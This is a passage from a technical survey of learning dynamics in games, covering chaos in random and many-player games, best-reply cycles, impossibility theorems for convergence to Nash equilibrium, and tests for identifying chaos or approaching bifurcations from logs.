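The way small deviations from even mixing develop helps explain the rest of the map. In a zero-sum game, when one player changes strategy, the other's response works against the change, so deviations rotate without growing, and a small amount of forgetting makes them shrink. If both players' payoffs are identical, the response rewards the change further, and the pair moves towards one of many pure equilibria. When the payoffs are uncorrelated or partly opposed, some combinations of deviations grow while they rotate. The players then move away from even mixing, but have no common interest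 that would lead them to settle elsewhere.

A rough calculation that assumes nearly even mixing puts the boundary at $\alpha/\beta = 1 + \Gamma$ for $\Gamma$ between −1 and 0. Here the intensity $\beta$ is measured relative to the typical payoff differences between actions when the opponent mixes evenly. The more exact calculation for very many actions also puts the boundary at 0 when $\Gamma = -1$, but at about 1.65 instead of 1 when $\Gamma = 0$, because players at the fixed point no longer mix evenly. Partly competitive games are therefore harder to learn than purely competitive ones.

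In the chaotic region, a player may use an action often for a while and then almost never, with a probability as low as $10^{-72}$. Payoffs alternate between calm periods and bursts of large changes, which Galla and Farmer compare to financial markets. The resemblance doesn't show that learning causes market volatility, since other mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

They also conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because predicting motion in many dimensions from past play would take an unrealistic amount of data. Their simulations do not test this, because they use only one type of learning.

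To judge whether people might be in the chaotic region, Galla and Farmer looked at parameter values that others had fitted to experiments. The pooled data gave $\alpha/\beta \approx 0.03$, which could be low enough. But the experiments used games with few actions, and the fitted values of $\kappa$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, while the simulations fix $\kappa$ at 1. For players who average, $1/\beta$ matters instead of $\alpha/\beta$, so a long memory would not put them in the chaotic region.

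### More players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the method to $p$ players, each of whose payoffs depends on everyone's actions. For games with very many actions and uncorrelated payoffs, they calculated that learning has a single stable fixed point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}.$$

| Players | Smallest stable $\alpha/\beta$ |
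|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 52.1 |

With many players, nearly the same limit applies to games with negatively correlated payoffs. For any fixed $\alpha/\beta$, adding enough players therefore makes learning unstable. Even zero-sum games lose their special stability with more than two players, partly because many players cannot all be strongly opposed to each other. In a zero-sum game with 11 players, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only −0.1.

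The calculation shows where the fixed point becomes unstable, but not what replaces it. Sanders and colleagues used simulations to find that out. These had to be small, because storing the payoffs for ten players with ten actions each would take a hundred billion numbers. They simulated two players with 50 actions each, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4. The unstable region grew with the number of players, though with five players it was smaller than the theory predicts.

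Sanders and colleagues classified a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor started to repeat after 500,000 steps. Some runs that looked chaotic for a long time suddenly settled, so this test can mistake a long transient for chaos. They report that Lyapunov exponents, which they computed but did not publish, confirmed chaos in most of the unstable region.

The result also depends on how the intensity of choice $\beta$ changes when players are added. When a player has more opponents, their varied actions average out more, so the payoffs to the player's own actions differ less. Sanders and colleagues compensate by multiplying $\beta$ by $\sqrt{N^{p-1}}$. They argue that players would otherwise hardly respond to payoffs.

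If the original intensity of choice is held fixed instead, the conclusion reverses, and more players make learning more stable near even mixing because each has less to react to. By their formula, with ten actions each, learning is stable down to an $\alpha/\beta$ of about 0.52 for two players and 0.033 for five. The result in the two-route game also depended on whether drivers respond less to a given delay as their number grows.

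### Counting cycles of best replies

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) try to predict from the payoffs alone whether a game is hard to learn. They look for *best-reply cycles*, like those in the penalty-kick and rock-paper-scissors examples, and find that these cycles predict when six well-known learning rules will fail to converge. Biologists use some of these rules, and experiments with people support others.

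A link is plausible because players who respond strongly to payoffs mostly choose their best reply. The link cannot be exact, because a particular cycle's stability can also depend on the size of the payoffs.

These cycles become more common as games get larger. If payoffs are uncorrelated, every action is equally likely to be the best reply. Each new reply then has a one-in-$N$ chance of being the player's current action, which means that the pair has reached an equilibrium. It may also be an action the player used earlier, which closes a cycle, and this becomes more likely as the list of earlier actions grows. Working out these chances gives:

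| Actions per player | Games without any best-reply cycle | Starting points that lead to an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 60% | 64% |
| 10 | 39% | 48% |
| 50 | 10% | 23% |

The second column is higher for larger games because a game can contain both a cycle and an equilibrium. Negative correlation makes cycles even more common, as seen in the two-action games. Wiese and Heinrich (2021) show in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* that the share of games that always converge and have a given number of pure equilibria falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

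### The order of moves

With more than two players, whether best replies reach a pure equilibrium depends on the order in which players move. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) find in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that if players take turns in a fixed order, best replies reach a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small share of large games. If the next player to move is chosen at random, best replies reach a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one.

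The games and the players' replies are the same whether the order of moves is fixed or random. With a fixed order, if a combination of actions recurs at the same point in the order, the same moves follow as before, so play is trapped in a cycle. With a random order, a different player may move the second time and lead play out of the cycle. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, prove that such a way out exists in almost every game with many players, no ties between payoffs and at least one pure equilibrium. In these games, best replies can lead from any combination of actions that is not a pure equilibrium to each of the pure equilibria.

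With two players the order makes no difference, because a player who moves twice in a row has no reason to change anything the second time. Games with uncorrelated payoffs have one pure equilibrium on average, but about 37% of large ones have none to reach. Reaching an equilibrium may also take very long, since 20 players with two actions each have more than a million possible combinations of actions. Still, the result shows that frequent cycles under one fixed order are weak evidence that learning in large games fails in general.

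### Networks and exploration

In many real systems, people or programs interact directly with only a few others. In a *network game*, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Researchers often study such games with a form of Q-learning in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where a higher temperature $T$ means more exploration. This form of Q-learning is the averaging rule with $\beta = 1/T$, so $T$ takes the place of the ratio $\alpha/\beta$.

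Suppose that every player has $d$ neighbours and plays some version of matching pennies with each, for payoffs of 1 and −1. Let $z_k$ be half the log-odds of player $k$ choosing heads, and $a$ the learning rate. Then

$$z_k' = (1-a)\,z_k + \frac{a}{T} \sum_{\text{neighbours } j} \pm\tanh z_j,$$

where the sign depends on whether player $k$ wants to match or mismatch neighbour $j$. The slope of $\tanh$ is never above 1. If two runs differ by at most $D$ in every player's $z$, after one round they therefore differ by at most $(1 - a + ad/T)\,D$. When $T$ is above $d$, this factor is below 1 and all runs converge to even mixing, whether the network has ten players or ten million.

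This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In a ring where every player wants to match the next one, except for one who wants to mismatch, learning with small steps makes mixing evenly between actions stable at any positive temperature for two players, above 0.5 for three and above about 0.95 for ten. This threshold approaches 1 as the ring grows, but never exceeds it. Aamal Hussain and colleagues also found that stability in randomly drawn network games depends on how densely the players are connected, not on their number.

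The drawback of this stability is that players who explore this much do not fully exploit their opponents' mistakes. At $T = 3$, a player who wants to match three neighbours still shows tails 12% of the time when all three always show heads.

### What the averaged equations leave out

These calculations assume that players know how well each action does on average against the others' current strategies, but real learners see one action at a time. In matching pennies with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, the averaged equations settle where both players choose each action half the time. When players see only the opponent's latest action, their probabilities keep fluctuating around one half, typically by about 11 percentage points. Close to the stability limit, sampling alone can move them between roughly 20% and 80%, so an observer could hardly tell noise around a fixed point from a cycle.

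Pangallo and colleagues found that this kind of noise blurs the boundaries between behaviours without changing the overall pattern. In their simulations of two-action games, the narrow windows of regular motion between chaotic ranges disappeared. Away from the boundary, the two kinds of behaviour could still be told apart. Players near a stable mixed strategy chose almost independently from round to round, while those in the unstable region tended to repeat their recent choices. Pangallo and colleagues suggest looking for this difference in experiments with people.

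Ordinary Q-learning also differs from the averaged equations because it updates only the estimate for the action the player took. Equations that update every action equally fast therefore leave out the outdated estimates proposed as the cause of the cycles in the three-route network.

### Do random games resemble real ones?

Sanders and colleagues write in their abstract that chaos "is the norm for complicated games with many players". In the introduction, they say only that complex behaviour may be the norm, at least under the type of learning they study.

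Whether this applies outside the model depends on whether real payoffs resemble random ones. Ten drivers choosing among three routes have 59,049 possible combinations of choices, so a random game would need 590,490 separate payoffs. In a real road network, the delay on each route depends only on how many drivers use it, so 30 numbers describe the whole game. A random draw would practically never produce such a game, which also has a potential function that helps learning to settle.

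Structure of this kind doesn't guarantee stability, as the two-route game shows, but because of it, the share of unstable games in a random sample is not an estimate of the share among real games. In an earlier version of their study, Pangallo, Farmer and Heinrich raise the possibility that real games are special in having no best-reply cycles, and say it would then be interesting to find out why. Answering that would require measuring the payoffs of many real interactions, but these studies use only computer-generated payoffs.

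## What decides the long-run behaviour: the cases compared

The table lists the nine cases and, for each, what changes one kind of behaviour into another.

| Case | What adapts | What it reacts to | Behaviour seen | What changes the behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, gradient descent | weights | slope of a fixed loss | settling, cycles, chaos, lasting oscillation near the threshold | step size times curvature | theorems for small models, training runs for larger ones |
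| X-15 autopilot | gain | oscillation in its own control loop | small intended limit cycle, large destructive one | gain relative to its critical value, speed of the control surfaces | flight records and one accident |
| Retrained models | a predictive model | data that its predictions changed | settling, cycles, growing swings | strength and direction of the feedback, penalty | theorems and simulations |
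| Language models reading their own output | text in the context | earlier text | two-step cycles, repetition, drift | instruction, temperature, how much text the program keeps | experiments |
| Matching pennies | two players' strategies | each other | recurrence, outward spirals, settling | form of the update | theorems |
| Rock-paper-scissors | strategies of two players or a group | each other | recurrence, chaos, cycles that lengthen | payoff for a tie | theorems, simulations, experiments with people |
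| Two routes | drivers' choices | yesterday's delays | settling, cycles, chaos | learning rate times number of drivers | theorems and simulations |
| Forecasters | forecasts and forecasting rules | prices that the forecasts moved | settling, slow swings, bubbles, constant change | direction of the feedback, forecasting rule | experiments with people and language models, simulations |
| Random games | strategies of players with many actions or many opponents | each other | one or many fixed points, cycles, chaos | memory loss, payoff correlation, number of players | simulations and approximate calculations |

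Researchers have recorded cycles in groups of people and in an aircraft, but all the evidence for chaos in these cases comes from equations and computer simulations.

### Reaction strength

In most of the cases, a strong enough reaction to feedback turns settling into cycling. The multiplier test gives the limit in the same way for several of them. Suppose that a learner moves its state by a step size $a$ times a correction, and that the correction falls by $k$ for every unit by which the state exceeds the fixed point. One step then multiplies a small deviation by

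$$m = 1 - ak,$$

and the fixed point is stable when $ak$ is between 0 and 2.

| System | Step size $a$ | Slope $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | learning rate | curvature of the loss |
| Retrained road forecast | fraction of the way to the latest observed delay | $1-b$, where $b$ is the feedback strength |
| Cobweb market | fraction of the last error that farmers correct | $1+s$, where $s$ is the fall in price per unit of forecast |
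| Route choice | learning rate × drivers × sum of the delay slopes | $x^*(1-x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the equilibrium share |

The test uses only the slope at the fixed point, so it can't be used to predict what happens once the state is far away. Three of the earlier examples can have the same multiplier, −1.2. Full retraining with $b = -1.2$ makes the road forecasts swing ever wider. Gradient descent on the quartic loss at $a = 1.1$ ends up in a small two-state cycle. With 2,200 drivers on two identical routes, the share on one route alternates between 75% and 25%. These outcomes differ because the correction changes differently further from the fixed point.

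A stable multiplier can also be misleading, because the system may not settle from every starting point. At $a = 0.9$, the minimum of the quartic loss has a multiplier of −0.8, but training that starts at 1.8 diverges. In the traffic model with fear of accidents, a stable equilibrium can coexist with a chaotic attractor.

Weaker reactions don't always help. They can't stabilise strongly self-fulfilling predictions, for which $k$ is negative, and in matching pennies they only slow the outward spiral of simultaneous steps. The language-model loops have no obvious step size to reduce.

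### Shared and opposed objectives

The formula extends to two learners with states $x$ and $y$. Suppose that a pull of strength $p$ draws each one back to the fixed point, and that each also reacts to the other:

$$x' = x + a(-px + cy), \qquad y' = y + a(-py + ex).$$

The slopes are then $k = p \pm \sqrt{ce}$.

 When the two share an objective, $c$ and $e$ are equal and the slopes are the real numbers $p \pm c$. When their interests are opposed, $e = -c$ and the slopes are the complex numbers $p \pm ic$, so deviations rotate. For complex slopes, the condition for stability becomes

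$$a < \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(k)}{|k|^2} = \frac{2p}{p^2+c^2}.$$

Matching pennies has no pull of its own ($p = 0$), so no step size satisfies this condition. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, any step size below 0.198 satisfies it. If learners share an objective and react to each other more strongly than the pull, one slope is negative and they move away from the fixed point together. They often reach another fixed point, as in random games with positively correlated payoffs.

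Abbadi and colleagues cite a more general result that, for follow-the-regularised-leader learners in continuous time, the only single points that attract all nearby paths are strict Nash equilibria, where every player would lose by switching strategy alone. A mixed-strategy equilibrium is never strict, so these learners need a change to their rule, such as forgetting, to settle at one.

A *potential function* $\Phi$, such as the one in the two-route game, makes a stronger guarantee possible for learners with compatible interests, because it falls whenever one of them improves their own result. For learners who follow slopes, one exists when the cross effects are equal. In the $xy$ game they are 1 and −1, so it has none. If the learners move continuously down the slope of $\Phi$, then

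$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\|\nabla\Phi\|^2.$$

$\Phi$ falls whenever the system moves, so the system cannot cycle, because a cycle would return $\Phi$ to its starting value. A function that falls along every path until the system reaches its final states is called a *Lyapunov function*. The function $V$ in the stability proof for adaptive controllers worked similarly.

With finite steps, if the curvature of $\Phi$ is nowhere above $\beta$,

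$$\Phi(x') \le \Phi(x) - a\left(1 - \frac{a\beta}{2}\right)\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|^2.$$

The function therefore falls at every step when $a$ is below $2/\beta$. This condition has the same form as the multiplier test, but it uses the largest curvature anywhere, so it covers every starting point. It doesn't determine which minimum the system reaches.

With larger steps, the potential is no longer guaranteed to fall. In the two-route game with many drivers, the potential is half the total delay. With 2,500 drivers and a first-day share of 60%, the average trip takes 26 minutes on the first day, 27 on the second and 29 on the third, so the potential rises even though every driver shifts towards the road that was quicker the day before.

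Learning systems can cycle without opposed interests. In Shapley's game, the cycle gives both players more than the equilibrium does, and a language model can alternate between two paraphrases with no opponent. Stronger opposition also doesn't always make it harder for learning to settle. In random games, partly opposed players needed more forgetting to settle than fully opposed ones.

### Delay

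A learner that uses old information may correct an error that no longer exists. If the correction depends on the deviation $n$ steps ago, the limit on $ak$ falls from 2 to

$$2\sin\frac{\pi}{4n+2}.$$

The limit is 1 for a delay of one step, 0.62 for two, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. At the limit, a system with a delay of $n$ steps repeats a cycle of $4n+2$ steps, so a ten-step delay produces a 42-step cycle.

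On the X-15, the control surfaces could move only so fast, which added a delay that grew with the size of the command. Delay also contributes to the outward spiral in the $xy$ game. Taking turns stops the spiral because one player then responds to the other's current strategy.

A gradual response has a different effect from a late one. If road delays adjust only partly before each retraining, the slow response acts like a smaller step, because each retraining uses the current delays.

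### Memory and forgetting

Forgetting a fraction $f$ of the accumulated past at every step changes the multiplier from $1-ak$ to $1-f-ak$. This explains why forgetting destabilised route choice and stabilised matching pennies. In route choice, $k$ is positive, so forgetting lowers the stability limit on $ak$ from 2 to $2-f$. In matching pennies, $k$ is imaginary, and subtracting $f$ moves the multipliers inside the unit circle if $a$ is small enough.

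If players average past payoffs instead of adding them up, each new payoff also has the weight $f$. The multiplier is then $1 - f(1+ak)$, so $f$ acts as a step size. A long memory stabilises these players because it makes $f$ small.

The formula doesn't cover every kind of memory. GPT-4 forecasters that saw their reasoning from only one earlier round did not settle, and in loops that append text, a longer transcript made a disturbance last longer. In both cases the memory changes what the model reads, and nobody has reduced the memory's effect to a single multiplier.

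### Exploration, regularisation and noise

Regular exploration and penalties on extreme strategies often provide the pull $p$ that opposed learners lack. Like forgetting, they cause a permanent error unless they pull towards the equilibrium. Extragradient steps avoid this error.

Exploration can also keep a system from settling. The Q-learning drivers in the three-route network explored at a constant rate, and in some settings their travel times cycled. In the Santa Fe stock market, random mutation kept changing the traders' rules even when the changes brought no benefit.

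Noise has no consistent effect. It helps text escape a repetition loop, and a random order of moves helps many players escape a best-reply cycle. In the $xy$ game with infinitely small steps, noise drives the players further from equilibrium on average. Near a stable fixed point, it produces fluctuations that can look like a cycle.

### The number of variables

In random games, more players made learning less stable as long as each player kept responding strongly to payoffs. But in network games with enough exploration, stability depended on how many neighbours each player had, not on the total number of players. Even a system with one variable, such as the two-route map, can be chaotic.

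How many variables a system needs for chaos depends on whether it changes continuously or in steps. The *Poincaré–Bendixson theorem* concerns systems with two variables that change continuously, called flows. The version used in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) requires the flow to be smooth and have finitely many fixed points. Every path that stays bounded then approaches a fixed point, a closed loop, or a set of fixed points with paths connecting them, so chaos is impossible.

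The reason is that paths in a plane cannot cross, since the state alone determines the direction of motion. A path that returns close to its earlier course must stay on one side of it, so it can only spiral or form a closed loop. A system that moves in steps can jump over its earlier course, so the theorem doesn't apply. With three variables, a path can pass above or below itself. Rock-paper-scissors has four variables, and its conserved quantity reduces them only to three, so the theorem doesn't apply there either.

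Czechowski and Piliouras prove that some much larger games have the same simple behaviour when the learners use smooth follow-the-regularised-leader rules in continuous time. Each player must have two actions and payoffs that depend on at most one other player, and the game must not split into independent parts. The number of players and the size of the payoffs don't matter. The proof relies on an older theorem about rings of variables in which each one responds only to itself and its predecessor, always in the same direction.

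In one of their examples, five players form a ring, and each tries to choose a different action from the player before. A player who succeeds gets a payoff of 1 or 3, depending on the action. The players' total payoff is 3.75 at the equilibrium, but from almost all starting points in the simulations they approach a cycle with an average total of 8.

Long-run behaviour depends on the restriction on who affects whom. In a three-player game where everyone affects everyone else, simulations show a chaotic attractor, even though each player still has only two actions. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) gives another example, a network of matching-pennies games in which extra connections lead to motion on a doughnut-shaped surface.

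### Why no simple rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

Potential functions and small networks help learning converge only in particular classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no *uncoupled* learning rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may use everyone's current strategy but only their own payoffs.

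One version of the proof uses Jordan's game, in which three players each choose between two actions and want to choose differently from the next player. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. A small change in player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium so that player 1 chooses the first action 51% of the time, while the other two still choose each action half the time. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium.

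Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled player 1 must also rest at 51% in the original game when the others mix evenly. Player 1 therefore never corrects a small deviation of their own. The same is true of the other two players, so every diagonal entry in the matrix of partial derivatives is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of these entries, which is zero, so they can't all have negative real parts. Stability in a flow requires that they all do.

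Hart and Mas-Colell assume smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the current state, and they require the equilibrium to pass this stability test. They don't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the obstacle is that players don't know each other's payoffs, rather than a particular way of learning. In zero-sum games, players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's, so convergence there is consistent with the theorem.

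Uncoupled rules can also reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player takes the action indicated by a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found that random experimentation and a memory of the last two periods are enough to reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Johnston and colleagues prove that no simpler rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but that one such rule does so in all but an exponentially small share of those with many players.

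*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) removes the restriction on information, so players may know all the payoffs. Time may be continuous or discrete, but the rule must still be continuous and deterministic and leave every Nash equilibrium unchanged. Convergence requires a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of them.

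The counterexample is a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed ring. If every point in the space of all strategies converged to the ring in this sense, the space would shrink continuously into a thin band around the ring. This is topologically impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not.

This definition of convergence is strict. It excludes a disc in which every interior point moves straight up and every point on the rim stays still, even though all paths end on the rim. Each path also starts on the rim, and a function that is constant on the rim cannot fall all the way along such a path.

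The ring is also exceptional, because almost any small change in the payoffs breaks it into isolated equilibria. In games without such coincidences in the payoffs, a rule can pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from any starting point. For approximate equilibria, the impossibility extends to a set of games with positive measure, so a game drawn at random could be one of them. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, allows an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. According to the 2023 version, this extension applies only to rules that stop at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random rules. A rule that jumps to random strategies eventually comes close to an equilibrium, but this can take exponentially long.

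### The difficulty of computing each step

To move straight towards an equilibrium, players must first know where it is. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore ask whether a rule can always converge if players must be able to compute each step efficiently. They show that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. If players could also efficiently compute the direction of a straight-line rule, they could find the equilibrium on that line. This would efficiently solve a PPAD-complete problem, which most experts think is impossible.

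Similar results hold for a rule that divides the strategies into regions with different equilibria, and for any efficient rule with an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. Each kind of rule, if it existed, would imply that two complexity classes researchers believe to be different are equal.

Biggar and colleagues shift the question from whether a rule that converges in every game exists to whether one can be computed efficiently. Their *Impossibility Conjecture*, which remains open, is that none can unless P = PPAD. The known difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't prove the conjecture, because a rule with easily computed steps might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues also show that a common proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at selected points, is unlikely to work.

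### Learning rules that imitate other systems

Learning can be hard to predict even when we don't expect it to reach equilibrium. In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) prove that the replicator dynamics can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system to any desired accuracy, given a suitable game. The system being approximated must have finitely many variables and a state space that can be smoothly deformed into a set of mixed strategies. The game has finitely many actions, and its players all have the same payoff matrix and starting strategy.

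The construction uses equations from ecology for competing species, in which each population's growth rate depends on the sizes of the others. If a growth rate depends on a product such as $xy$, one can treat the product as another population, because its growth rate is the sum of those of $x$ and $y$. Adding enough of these populations makes all the growth rates linear, and the replicator dynamics can reproduce the resulting equations.

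Andrade and colleagues, for example, embed the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, in the learning dynamics of a game. The players' regret per unit of time still goes to zero, so low regret does not imply regular behaviour. The theorem shows what some specially built games can do, but not how often such behaviour occurs in games people actually play.

Biggar and colleagues propose describing a game by the attractors of its replicator dynamics instead of its Nash equilibria, and conjecture that an efficient algorithm can find them. If they are right, we could know the region where play will end up, even when the motion inside it is as complicated as that of the Lorenz system.

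## How to tell which behaviour a running system has, and what can be relied on

People who run a learning system often have a log of its past states but no usable formula for its update rule. Several tests can help them identify its behaviour from that log or from extra runs. The map $x \to x - a\,x(x^2-1)$ from the quartic example illustrates their results. It settles at $a = 0.9$, alternates between two values at $a = 1.1$ and is chaotic at $a = 2$.

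| Test | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1.1$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state plotted against the previous one | one point | two points | a curve |
| Autocorrelation at lags 1, 2 and 3 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 (with slight noise) | −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gap between two nearly equal runs | shrinks by 20% per step | shrinks by 82% every two steps | triples per step on average |
| Lyapunov exponent | −0.22 | −0.86 | 1.10 |
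| 0-1 test, without noise | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Tests that need only a log

The easiest test is to plot each state against the one before. At $a = 2$ the points lie on the curve $3x - 2x^3$, whereas independent random numbers would form a shapeless cloud. If the state has many variables, the curve may be impossible to see, but a *recurrence plot* still works. It marks every pair of times at which the system was in nearly the same state, so a cycle appears as evenly spaced diagonal lines. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi found such lines when two neural networks learned matching pennies by Q-learning (*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

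The *autocorrelation* at lag $k$ is the correlation between the state and the state $k$ steps earlier. The *spectrum* is the same information arranged by frequency, and it has sharp peaks when the system cycles. Both look the same for the chaos at $a = 2$ as for noise. With $x = \sqrt2\cos\varphi$, each step triples the angle, and over a long run $\cos\varphi$ is uncorrelated with $\cos 3\varphi$, $\cos 9\varphi$ and so on, so the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag, as it is for independent random numbers.

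Slow drift can make noise look orderly. If random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1 are added to a trend that rises steadily from 0 to 20, the autocorrelation at short lags is about 0.97, even though the fluctuations are unrelated to one another.

### Repeated runs and the Lyapunov exponent

Engineers who can restart a system can compare two runs from nearly identical starting states. If the system uses random numbers, both runs need the same ones, because different random numbers alone will make the runs diverge.

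At $a = 0.9$, the slope of the map at the minimum is −0.8, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ and errors shrink. At $a = 2$, the slope changes from step to step. For a run starting at 0.5, the first five slopes have magnitudes 1.5, 6.4, 2.9, 1.7 and 5.5, and their logarithms average 1.11. The long-run average is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, because every step triples the angle. An error of one part in ten billion therefore grows to full size in about $\ln(10^{10})/\ln 3 \approx 21$ steps.

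Two runs can also separate without chaos if they approach different attractors. At $a = 0.9$, a run that starts at 1.45 settles at 1 and one that starts at 1.46 settles at −1, so the gap between them grows 200-fold.

A short record can be just as misleading, because it can make a run that later settles look chaotic. A run at $a = 0.9$ that starts at 0.001 begins near the hump at zero, where errors grow. Its estimated exponent is 0.62 over the first ten steps, but falls towards −0.22 as the run settles. A system that passes slowly through a "ghost" can also seem to have converged when it hasn't, and no finite record can rule out a later change.

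Analysts who have only a log look for moments when the system was in nearly the same state and measure how fast the states that followed separated. Noise can spoil this estimate. If random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturb the map at $a = 0.9$, two states that are 0.0001 apart will typically be about 0.014 apart one step later, even though the rule itself pulls them together.

This may explain a puzzling result from matching pennies. Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.039, which is evidence of chaos by their own criteria, but they describe the behaviour as cycling. They caution that such estimates can depend on how much of the start of a run the analyst discards.

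### The 0-1 test for chaos

The *0-1 test* needs neither the update rule nor repeated runs. Gottwald and Melbourne (2009), in *On the Implementation of the 0-1 Test for Chaos*, describe the procedure. Take a series of measurements $\phi(1), \phi(2), \ldots$, choose an angle $c$ and compute

$$p(n) = \sum_{j=1}^n \phi(j)\cos jc, \qquad q(n) = \sum_{j=1}^n \phi(j)\sin jc.$$

The point $(p, q)$ moves like a walker who turns by the angle $c$ before every step and uses the measurements as step lengths. If the measurements are regular, the walker stays within a bounded area for almost every angle. If they are chaotic, the walker wanders as if at random, and the average squared distance covered in $n$ steps grows in proportion to $n$. The score $K$ is the correlation between this squared distance and $n$, after a correction for the average of the measurements. A few angles resonate with a cycle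 and give false results, so the analyst takes the median $K$ over about 100 random angles.

*On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos* (Gottwald and Melbourne, 2009) proves that, with enough data, the test's score is 0 for periodic and quasiperiodic motion and 1 for sufficiently strong chaos. The score doesn't measure how strong the chaos is.

The test can fail in several ways when data are limited:

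- Just inside the chaotic range of the logistic map, 2,000 measurements gave a score of only 0.027. The score rose as the record got longer, which is how an analyst can recognise weak chaos.
- Measuring too often hides chaos. For the Lorenz system, 100,000 measurements taken every 0.005 time units gave a score near 0, while 5,000 taken every 0.05 units gave a score near 1.
- Noise makes the walker wander too, so a settled system with noise can score close to 1. Gottwald and Melbourne offer a correction that makes the test less sensitive to noise, but it also makes weak chaos harder to detect. They consider this trade-off unavoidable in any test for chaos.
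- Barrow and Levin, in *A Test of a Test for Chaos*, found that the test misses chaos that is only temporary.

### Sweeping a parameter

Changing one setting in small steps and repeating the tests at each value takes the most work, but it shows how close the current setting is to a threshold. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues varied how much exploration remained at the end of training, the matching-pennies learners settled if none remained and cycled if a small amount did.

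If each run in a parameter sweep starts from the final state of the previous run, the sweep may follow one attractor and miss others. Sweeping in both directions and restarting from varied states reduce this risk. The parameter must also change slowly, because an instability takes time to become visible.

### Early warnings and false alarms

A system that is still stable may show signs that it is nearing a threshold. Near a fixed point with multiplier $m$ and small random disturbances of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the state is $\sigma^2/(1-m^2)$ and the autocorrelation at lag 1 is $m$. As $m$ approaches 1 or −1, disturbances take longer to fade, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In the quartic example, the variance is 2.8 times $\sigma^2$ at $a = 0.9$ and 25 times $\sigma^2$ at $a = 0.99$. The autocorrelation falls towards −1 before period doubling and rises towards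 1 before a fixed point vanishes.

These signs worked fairly well in an experiment with clusters of chick heart cells. In 23 clusters, a drug made the intervals between beats start to alternate, which is a period doubling. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated $m$ from the autocorrelation in *Predicting the onset of period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation*, and it fell towards −1 as expected in 18 of the 23 records. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) reports that a trained classifier identified the coming period doubling in 16 records.

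Early warning signals have worked in other controlled experiments. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the ecosystem changed. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports no false warnings in a laboratory device where heat drives sound waves, but the warnings gave less notice when the parameter changed faster.

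Results from ordinary monitoring are much worse. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested warning methods on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. In monthly data, one machine-learning detector recognised 92% of the records that led to a critical transition but wrongly flagged 80% of those that did not. If 10 lakes out of 100 were approaching a transition, this detector would flag about 9 of them and 72 of the other 90. Only 11% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 10% for lakes picked at random.

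*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five bee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. It scored each indicator on a scale where 1 means the indicator separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Variance and autocorrelation scored between 0.32 and 0.53. Average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 to 0.66. In the paper's simulations, one year of data gave no lasting significant warning at any sampling rate, and even in a much longer record the warnings took about 1,600 days to become significant.

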